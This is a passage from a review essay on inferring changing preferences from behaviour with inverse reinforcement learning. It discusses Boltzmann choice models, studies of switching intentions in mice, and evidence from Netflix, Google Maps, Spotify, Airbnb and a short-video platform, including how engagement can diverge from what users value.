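The larger problem is that people repeat their mistakes. The Boltzmann rule with a known reward treats mistakes as independent, so seeing one doesn't change the prediction for the next time the player is in the same situation. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole strategies instead of single moves. A strategy's probability is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected total reward, with extra weight for consistent strategies. Each observed move then changes the estimate of how this person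 plays.

In a simplified example, someone walks to work by route A, worth 0, or route B, worth 1, and β is 2. The ordinary Boltzmann rule predicts route A with probability 11.9% every morning, even after the person has taken it four days in a row. Now suppose each person has one of two habits, taking route A on 90% of mornings or taking route B on 90% of mornings. Applying the Boltzmann formula to the average daily value of each habit gives the A habit a starting probability of 16.8%. The predicted chance of route A is then 23% on the first morning, 62% after the person has taken it once and 90% after four times.

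In Overcooked, this approach predicted people's actions nearly as well as a neural network trained to imitate other people in the same kitchen. The only human data the approach needed was the player's earlier moves in the same game. For actions other than "stay", it predicted the correct action slightly less often than the imitation network.

Habits also make a long history less informative about preferences. Suppose the analyst starts out 50% sure that the person values route A more. If the four walks along route A are independent Boltzmann choices, the belief rises to 99.97%. With the two habits above, it rises only to 83%, and further walks along route A hardly change it. By then the analyst knows the habit and is unsure only whether it is a good one. Similarly, a hundred clicks from a user who opens the news tab every morning may be little more evidence than one.

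Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that the Boltzmann rule can still identify the best behaviour if people choose the best options most often. So Laidlaw and Dragan's argument that the rule can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone if it can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is too strong as a general claim. But the theorem doesn't cover some of the Overcooked players, who repeatedly made the same poor move in the same situation. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but left that test to future work.

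### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Animal experiments have mostly addressed how rewards change. Early work, including *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, a study of how worms respond to temperature, assumed a fixed reward function. Later researchers used recordings, published by Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues in 2021, of mice moving freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 locations, and at each one a mouse could stay, go left, go right or turn back. Ten thirsty mice had a water port at the end of one passage, while ten others that weren't thirsty had none.

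Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, represent the changing reward as a mixture of fixed maps:

r_t(s) = Σ w_k(t) · m_k(s), with the sum running over the maps k.

Each map m_k gives every location s a value, and the weight w_k(t) is how much that map matters at time t. The weights can change slightly at each step, but the method penalises large changes. If one map rewards only the water port and another only the entrance, the first map's weight falls and the second's rises when a mouse loses interest in water and wants to go home. In the model, the mouse looks ahead and chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

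The researchers selected 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, and fitted the model to 80% of each set. For the thirsty mice, the method found a water map and a home map. The water port was the most rewarding location for about the first six seconds, and then the entrance became more rewarding. For the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which made the entrance unattractive and many other locations rewarding. On the remaining trips, it predicted both groups' moves much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

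The difference between the groups is encouraging evidence for the method, which had no data on which mice were thirsty. But thirst wasn't the only difference between the groups, because only the thirsty mice had a water port. A cleaner test would put thirsty and well-watered mice in identical labyrinths with water ports.

The fall in the reward for water is also hard to interpret. Ashwood and colleagues attribute it to satiation and fatigue, but the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. The model has no variable for whether water is available, so it would represent leaving an empty port as a loss of interest in water. A feed operator could make the same mistake with a user who stops clicking on a series after watching every episode.

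### Gradual drift or sudden switches?

Ashwood and colleagues' model assigns every trip the same weights at each moment after it starts. This can make abrupt changes look gradual. If different mice suddenly head home after four, six and eight seconds, their average interest in water falls in steps, and with many mice the steps blend into a smooth curve.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that an animal's intentions switch suddenly. At each step, the animal has one of a few intentions, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching depends only on the current intention, as in a standard hidden Markov model. The method alternates between estimating which intention was active at each step, using the Baum–Welch calculations, and inferring each intention's reward function from the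 steps assigned to it.

On the same labyrinth trips, the switching model predicted held-out moves better than the smooth one for both groups of mice. When it included more than one intention, it also scored better on a measure that penalises extra parameters, and it scored best with two. Zhu and colleagues labelled the two intentions "thirsty" and "tired" for the thirsty mice, and "exploring" and "tired" for the others. They concluded that a step function probably describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve.

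The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sudden switching, because the two models use different methods to infer each reward function. In a simulated test, Zhu and colleagues' method did better even when both models had only one intention. Zhu and colleagues also ran their model from ten random starting points and kept the run with the best score on the held-out trips, so those trips were no longer a fully independent test. Ashwood and colleagues also used held-out trips to choose their model's settings.

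Zhu and colleagues also studied nine thirsty mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. The working spout changed once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and chosen correctly in 75% of the last 15. The data covered 64 sessions of about 87 trials each. In the model, each situation consisted of the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes.

The researchers chose a version with three intentions. In "exploitation", mice stayed with a spout that worked and switched after an error, choosing correctly 86% of the time. In "disengaged", they usually stayed after a success but chose at random after an error, and were correct 64% of the time. In "exploration", they usually switched after either outcome and were correct 56% of the time. Exploitation became less likely just after the working spout changed, then more likely again as performance improved.

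These patterns fit the task, but they may not reflect changes in what the mice wanted. A thirsty mouse probably wants water in all three cases. The three reward functions could instead describe different beliefs about which spout works, or different levels of attention. Researchers could test this by giving a mouse a drink halfway through a session and checking whether the inferred reward for water falls while the rule for finding it stays the same.

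### Switches that depend on the past

A memoryless switching rule models satiation and fatigue poorly. A mouse that has drunk ten times is more likely to stop than one that has drunk once, even if both currently have the "thirsty" intention. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke and colleagues (2025) let an animal's rewards and choices depend on its past decisions and surroundings. Their model did better on animal data than models without this dependence. But tracking history quickly increases the number of situations. Tracking two successive locations in the labyrinth, for example, raises it from 127 to 16,129.

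Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, instead summarise the history with a small neural network that can carry information forward from any earlier step. The network gives the probability of each intention, and the method combines this with how well each intention explains the mouse's move. As in Zhu and colleagues' model, each intention has a fixed reward function.

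They tested the model on 238 sequences of 500 steps each from the thirsty mice, repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. With three intentions, which they called water, home and explore, the average log-probability of a held-out move was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model and −0.87 for a model with a single fixed reward. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the actual move a probability of 52%, 48% and 42%, respectively.

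Some of this improvement may come from giving the network the mouse's current move, as well as its location, before it assigns the intentions at each step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one intention that goes left 90% of the time and another that goes right 90% of the time. Before the turn, the best possible prediction gives each direction a probability of 50%. A network that receives the turn first can pick the matching intention and give the turn a probability of 90%, without having learned anything about the mouse. The method discourages rapid switching in the labyrinth, which should limit this effect, but a fair comparison would withhold the current move from the network.

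Held-out prediction also doesn't determine how many intentions there are. The score in the labyrinth kept improving up to six intentions, the largest number tested, although the gains became smaller. On recordings of people steering robot arms, it rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six. Sheng and colleagues still used four for the robot arms, because with more intentions the segments became too short to interpret. An operator applying a similar method to clicks would have to decide whether a user has three interests or six based partly on which answer is easier to describe.

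The newest paper, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026), presents a framework that allows both sudden and gradual change. Mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during each trial, while the inferred rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed as they learned. In both cases, the models predicted held-out actions and reproduced key features of the animals' behaviour. The labyrinth result raises the same problem as the film subscriber who is still learning, because a mouse may value the goal equally throughout and only gradually learn how to reach it.

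### Checking the reward itself

Predicting held-out moves tests the combination of a reward function, a choice model and a rule for how preferences change. A change to any of the three can improve the predictions. Different reward functions can also predict exactly the same moves, as they can when preferences are fixed.

In Sheng and colleagues' own simulation, the model that best predicted the agent's moves did not have the smallest error for every reward. The agent heads for a goal and becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier. They measured the error of each inferred reward as how much worse the behaviour it implied was than the agent's own, judged by the true reward. Their history-dependent model predicted the agent's moves best and had the smallest error for the reward behind giving up, at 5.60 against 6.74 for a model with a single reward. For the reward behind reaching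 the goal, the single-reward model had the smaller error, at 2.06 against 2.40. The margin of error on the 2.40 was 0.37, so this difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that better prediction had improved that reward.

An animal's true reward function is unknown, so researchers need something else to check inferred rewards against. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, from mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards. The rewards inferred from the mice's behaviour had a correlation of about 0.3 with the measured dopamine. This is one of the few checks that doesn't rely on the behaviour itself. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in dopamine, and dopamine isn't a direct measure of preference, since it also responds to other things, such as whether a reward was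 expected.

Other checks depend more on what researchers already assume. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compared its inferred reward maps of the labyrinth with maps from another study and handmade maps. The handmade map for exploration gave every location the same low reward of 0.3. Close agreement with a handmade map shows that the method found what the researchers expected, but the mice may have been more interested in some passages than others.

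A stronger test would be to change the mice's internal state by varying how much water each one had before the experiment, while keeping the labyrinth the same. The inferred reward for water should then fall as the amount increases, but the reward for exploring need not change in the same way. In an equivalent test with people, researchers might pay them different amounts for reaching different targets in a game, without telling the analyst which target paid more. A method that passed would have recovered a goal the researchers had set, but not necessarily a preference people already had.

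### From minutes to months

These experiments produce much denser data than a feed does. Sheng and colleagues' 238 sequences contain 119,000 moves among 127 locations, an average of 937 visits per location. A feed user may never see the same slate twice, so an analyst has to assume that different headlines are similar enough to compare. An error in that assumption could look like a change in taste.

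The laboratory environments are also simpler than a feed. The labyrinth's layout doesn't change in response to the mouse's choices, and the rules of Overcooked stay the same throughout a game, whereas a recommender adapts its slates to earlier clicks.

The changes happen on very different timescales. A mouse in the labyrinth can switch from seeking water to heading home within seconds, then seek water again later the same night. Researchers can therefore observe the same change many times and combine the observations. They can also make the mouse thirsty again and repeat the test. Someone whose interest in politics grows over a year may go through that change only once, in the same period as a new job, an election and several updates to the recommender. The recommender's operator can't restore the user's earlier tastes to repeat the test.

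## Evidence from deployed platforms

Platforms hold records of millions of people making ordinary choices over months or years. But an analyst studying these records doesn't know what the people wanted, whereas an experimenter who sets the goal of a game does. The platform's recommendations also affect what people choose, so it's unclear whether a Netflix subscriber who watches a recommended thriller would have found and watched it anyway.

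### Taste and recommendation at Netflix

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of Netflix viewing comes from taste and how much from recommendations. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and have a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Their data cover about two million active U.S. users over 35 days in February and March 2025, with about 7,000 titles available. Each user's day counts as one choice, either of a single title or of nothing. If someone watched several titles, the researchers picked one at random.

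In their model, the value of title j to user i on day t is

a_it · b_j + bonus for title j if recommended + random shock.

b_j is a list of numbers describing the title's qualities, and a_it is how much the user currently cares about each quality. With Gumbel shocks, this is the Boltzmann rule, with β fixed at 1 and the value of watching nothing fixed at 0. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears, with separate values for the large banner at the top of the homepage, the 25 titles nearest the top left corner and the 100 nearest.

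The model learns b_j from what people watch, because genre and cast predict viewing poorly. It calculates a_it from the titles the user has already watched, using learned weights for how much each one counts. Inferred preferences can therefore change from day to day, but they are always the same for two people with the same viewing history. The model can't show whether a crime series gave someone a taste for crime or revealed one they already had, and Zielnicki and colleagues say that separating these explanations wasn't their main interest. Titles that a user saw on the homepage but never played don't affect a_it, which rules out the mere-exposure effect by assumption.

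To estimate the bonuses, the researchers need similar users who saw different recommendations. Netflix's recommender explores partly at random to learn. The researchers assume that once they account for the information the recommender had about users and titles, remaining differences in what people saw are as good as random. They estimated similar bonuses from data in which Netflix had deliberately randomised part of the homepage, which supports the assumption.

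That randomised experiment also provided the main test of the model. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more titles from one category, such as scripted shows, and fewer from outside it. The researchers calculated where the lost viewing went. If the titles shown less often lose 100 viewings and one promoted series gains 12, the "diversion ratio" for that series is 12%. They fitted the model to a control group and used it to predict these ratios. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ratios and accounted for 73% of their variation. With data on only 1% of the users, the model's score on this test was nearly 60% worse.

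This is good evidence that the model predicts how viewing responds to moderate changes in the homepage. The experiment didn't measure what users valued, so it didn't test whether a change in a_it over the 35 days was a change in taste.

Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to forecast how engagement and concentration would change if Netflix replaced its recommender. Engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which rises when a few titles account for most of the viewing.

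| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method of the 2010s | −4% | +37.5% |

Netflix didn't run these alternatives, and a homepage of random titles is a much bigger change than the ones in the experiment. The researchers think the true losses would be larger, because users would stop trusting the recommendations. But they used an untuned version of matrix factorisation, so a well-tuned one might lose less than 4%.

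They also asked why users who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than users who aren't. Suppose that on a given day, without a homepage recommendation, 0.1% of all users would watch a certain documentary, and 1% of the users the recommender picks for it would. If a recommendation triples everyone's chance of watching, 3% of the picked users will watch it. Of the 2.9-point gap between 3% and 0.1%, 0.9 points come from selection, since the picked users were keener to begin with. Another 0.2 come from exposure, the gain from recommending the documentary to an average user. The other 1.8 come from targeting, the extra gain from recommending it to keen users.

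For a typical recommended title on Netflix, an estimated 51.3% of the gap came from selection (tastes that the users picked by the recommender already had), 6.8% from exposure and 41.9% from targeting. Ignoring selection would therefore greatly overestimate the recommender's influence. The targeting share depends heavily on the formula, because the model gives a title the same bonus for every user, and under the Boltzmann rule that bonus adds more to a 1% chance than to a 0.1% chance. The study didn't estimate separately whether keen users respond more strongly.

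### Drivers and readers

In the largest published application of IRL to real choices, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred what drivers want from 110 million trips. This is a favourable case for IRL because the analyst knows the road network and each driver's destination, and the data cover only two weeks, which leaves little time for tastes to change. The largest model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate rewards for individual links in the network.

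The model that worked best treats the driver's next ten moves as those of a forward-looking Boltzmann chooser who considers every possible path. After that, it assumes the driver follows the best path. It was slightly more accurate than a model that used the Boltzmann rule all the way to the destination, and it took much less time to train. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider nearby options carefully and rely on a rough idea of the rest.

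Worldwide, the route with the highest inferred reward matched the driver's whole route 49.6% of the time. The comparison method, which picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8%. The relative gain was about 16% for driving and about 24% for mopeds and scooters in a smaller set of test areas. These figures measure agreement with what people did, though Barnes and colleagues describe the gain as an improvement in route quality. All the trips came from people using Google's navigation, so some drivers may have taken a road because the app suggested it.

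One of their examples shows how an inferred reward can differ from a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model gave it a large positive reward. This improves the recommended routes, but the reward corrects an error in the analyst's description of the environment rather than reflecting a preference for the gate. In a feed, a model could similarly infer a taste for a type of story when the real cause was a mistake in the log.

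Reading serialised fiction is closer to using a feed. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to 15 months of reading and payment records from a fiction platform. After each episode, readers decide whether to continue, which may require paying or waiting. The model includes the chapter text as part of the situation in which readers make this choice, and it allows for different types of reader. Two types, one that tends to pay and one that tends to wait for free access, account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

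The model sets the value of stopping to zero to separate the value of the current episode from that of later ones. Rawat and Rust discuss this exit-option assumption. Lee and colleagues used the results to simulate other pricing rules. The simulations favoured charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free. For readers who are willing to pay, making a weak episode free can help them get through it and lead to more purchases later.

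Cliffhangers make it doubtful that the value of stopping should be set to zero, since they are meant to make readers hate leaving a story unfinished. A related study with Vineet Kumar, *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, used changes in waiting times across 10,000 series on an American platform with over a million users. Very short waits can reduce sales, since readers may as well wait for the free episode. Where cliffhangers were strong, readers bought episodes even after drastic cuts in the wait. A model that sets the value of stopping to zero would attribute this whole effect to the appeal of the next episode.

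### How much does behaviour change over time?

*SIFT* (Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how individual people's choices change over several years, which none of the studies above does. It uses data from Airbnb, where guests can filter their searches by features such as a pool or the number of bedrooms. It compares each guest's filters in two separate twelve-month periods, matched by season so that differences between summer and winter trips don't distort the result. In the second period, 60–65% of guests had a different most-used filter. On average, 2.65 of a guest's five most-used filters were the same in both periods, and 44% of guests kept two or fewer.

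These figures show that old data can be a poor guide to a guest's next search, but they probably overstate the change in preferences. People search for holidays only now and then, so chance has a large effect on which filter a guest uses most in a year. Suppose a guest makes three filtered searches a year, each with a 60% chance of using the pool filter and a 40% chance of using the wifi filter. The guest's most-used filter will differ between two years 46% of the time, even though their preferences haven't changed. Dabriwal and colleagues excluded bots and checked that their results held for filters with stable overall use. Comparing two random halves of the same year would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

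Some of the real changes are in guests' circumstances. One guest went a year without using the crib filter, and then it became their most-used filter. The guest may have had a baby, so the change probably doesn't reflect a new taste. Airbnb also recommends filters to guests, so a change in its recommendations could change which filters they use.

Music gives more frequent data. *Where To Next?* (Sanna Passino, Maystre and colleagues, 2021) followed 10,000 Spotify users in Britain for 18 quarters, from early 2016 to mid-2020. It assigned each track to one of 4,430 genres and found that, on average, each user's mix of genres kept moving further from their mix in the first quarter.

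Their model forecasts each user's genre shares for the next quarter. It starts with a running average of the user's past shares, in which the latest quarter counts for 36%, then applies a table giving the fraction of listening that moves from each genre to each other genre from one quarter to the next. If the running average is 80% pop and 20% rap, and the table moves a tenth of pop listening to pop rap and leaves the rest in place, the forecast is 72% pop, 20% rap and 8% pop rap.

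The model's forecasts of the whole mix were only slightly better than repeating the previous quarter's mix, with an average error of 0.378 compared with 0.389. The error scale runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no overlap. The model was more useful for predicting the direction of change. It ranked a genre about to gain share above one about to lose share 69.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for assuming that each genre's latest rise or fall would continue.

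Listening changes in partly predictable ways, but the study can't show why, because its model doesn't include data on what Spotify recommended. If Spotify's playlists lead pop listeners to pop rap, the table will include that shift whether or not the listeners' tastes have changed. The study also included only users who were active in every quarter, which leaves out anyone who took a break or stopped using the service.

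Other changes may be too brief to count as changes in taste. *Ephemeral State-Dependent Recommendation for Digital Content* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes e-book readers who are currently focused on one genre from those exploring several. It treats both as passing states that a recommender should respond to, and reports a randomised experiment testing this idea on an e-book platform. An analyst who compared one week of focus with a later week of exploration might wrongly conclude that the reader's tastes had broadened.

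### When an average forecasts better than a trend

An operator who wants to keep up with changing users might rely on their latest choices, but these are noisy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LATTE*, work out when an average of all past behaviour gives a better forecast than the latest observation. In the simplest version, a user's taste for news moves by a fixed amount g every week, and each week's clicks give a reading of it with random error of standard deviation σ. The expected squared errors in forecasting the taste in week T are

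average of all past readings: T²g²/4 + σ²/(T − 1)

latest reading: g² + σ².

Averaging cancels most of the noise in individual readings, but the average is more out of date than the latest reading, which is only one week old. With ten past readings, the average forecasts better if g is less than about 0.18σ.

A straight line fitted to all ten readings has no systematic error in this model, and its expected squared error is 0.47σ². It therefore always beats the latest reading, but it beats the average only if g is more than about 0.11σ. Over the ten weeks, the user's taste has to move by roughly the size of the weekly noise before the trend is worth using. For someone who clicks only a few times a week, that could be a large change.

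Li and colleagues tested several forecasts on Amazon book reviews. They turned the text of each review into a list of numbers, subtracted the average for similar people who had reviewed the same book, and tried to predict the result for the user's next review. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, using the last review scored 0.785, extending the latest change scored 0.792, and mixing the last review with the long-run average scored 0.831. Neural networks trained on whole sequences did best, at up to 0.886. The test measured how people write about books, so it gives little direct evidence of how they choose them, although the formulas apply to any noisy measurement that drifts steadily.

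### When the recommender changes and the user may not

A lasting change in behaviour can also come from what the recommender learns. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

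The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the increase. It remains unclear how a few seconds of advice to go to bed could have increased use.

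Luo and colleagues argue that the videos gave the recommender information about its users. In a simplified version, the recommender assigns a 10% probability to a certain user liking celebrity videos, and shows such videos only if the probability is above 25%. This user does like them, but the recommender never shows any, so its estimate stays at 10%. Then the campaign puts one in the feed, and the user watches to the end. If fans do this 80% of the time and other users 20% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 31%, which is above the threshold. The recommender starts to show celebrity videos regularly, and the user spends more time on the app, even though the user's tastes haven't changed.

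After the campaign, treated users' feeds gave more weight to related content, as this explanation predicts, and Luo and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with it. The same pattern could arise if the videos gave some users a new interest in celebrities and the recommender adapted to it. To distinguish these explanations, the platform could stop the recommender from learning from the campaign for a random half of the treated users. If their use returned to normal while the other half's stayed high, the recommender's update would be responsible.

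The size of the effect is another reason to want such a test. Only 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder video, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came through the extra 16.2% of users who received one, each of them must have added late-night use equal to about 91% of the average user's. These users were already active at night, so the increase would be a smaller percentage of their own use, but still a large one for a single short video.

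An analyst who had the treated users' clicks but not their slates would see more interest in celebrities after April and might report a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues' method could avoid this mistake because it accounts for the slates.

### What people choose and what they endorse

A model that correctly explains people's clicks may still not capture what they want on reflection. *The Polarization Trap*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, gives an example from news sites. Partisan stories increased clicks or time on the site, but they reduced readers' willingness to pay and led more of them to cancel. A model trained only on clicks would infer that these readers wanted more partisan news.

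In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain such cases by modeling a user with two systems. System 1 is impulsive and keeps the user scrolling whenever the next item is tempting enough. System 2 weighs the value of the content against other uses of the time, but it decides only when the next item isn't tempting enough for system 1. The platform tries to make users happy but can observe only how much they consume.

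Suppose a user's feed has three posts a day worth 1 each, followed by posts worth nothing, and reading any post takes time worth 0.5. A user acting on system 2 reads three posts and leaves with a net value of 1.5. If the platform makes the posts more tempting, so that after the third one system 1 continues to each further post with probability 0.8, the user reads four extra posts on average. Engagement then rises from three posts to seven, and net value falls from 1.5 to −0.5.

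More engagement can also be a good sign. If the platform instead found five worthwhile posts a day, the user would read five and gain 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the effect on the user depends on which features of the content the platform changes to raise engagement. An operator who knows only the number of posts read can't tell whether the content has improved or only become more tempting.

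*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking by asking real users about the posts it selected for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed. The ranking showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological feed did. Users said the political posts the ranking selected made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer those posts to the ones in the chronological feed.

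The researchers also worked out which posts users would see if the feed were ranked by their stated preferences. Those posts contained less anger and hostility, but the ranking may also have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to prefer posts from their own side. Stated preferences have other problems too, since people may give the answer that sounds better, and years of using a feed may have influenced what they say they want as well as what they click.

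Another reply is to look at whether people come back. In the two-system model, system 2 decides whether to open the app. The user whose feed is worth −0.5 a day would stop opening the app if they foresaw the result. *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 paper by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues, builds on this idea. It assumes that impulses affect a user's return only briefly, while worthwhile content has a lasting effect. Under that assumption, the method can use the timing of visits to separate the two effects, and it worked on synthetic data.

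The assumption is less convincing for habits. Someone who reads gossip until two every morning also comes back every night, perhaps without deciding to. Cancelling a subscription is probably better evidence than staying away for a day, since it takes some deliberation. The news sites' cancellations revealed a problem that the clicks had not shown. But cancellations are rare and often come late, and they don't show which items the user regretted.

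Surveys could also test whether inferred changes in preferences are real. Researchers could ask the same users twice, several months apart, what they value, infer the change from their choices alone, and compare the results. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have validated inferred preference change against an independent measure in real users. Zielnicki and colleagues infer preferences that change from day to day, but check them only against viewing. Milli and colleagues collected users' own judgements, but didn't use them to test an inferred change.
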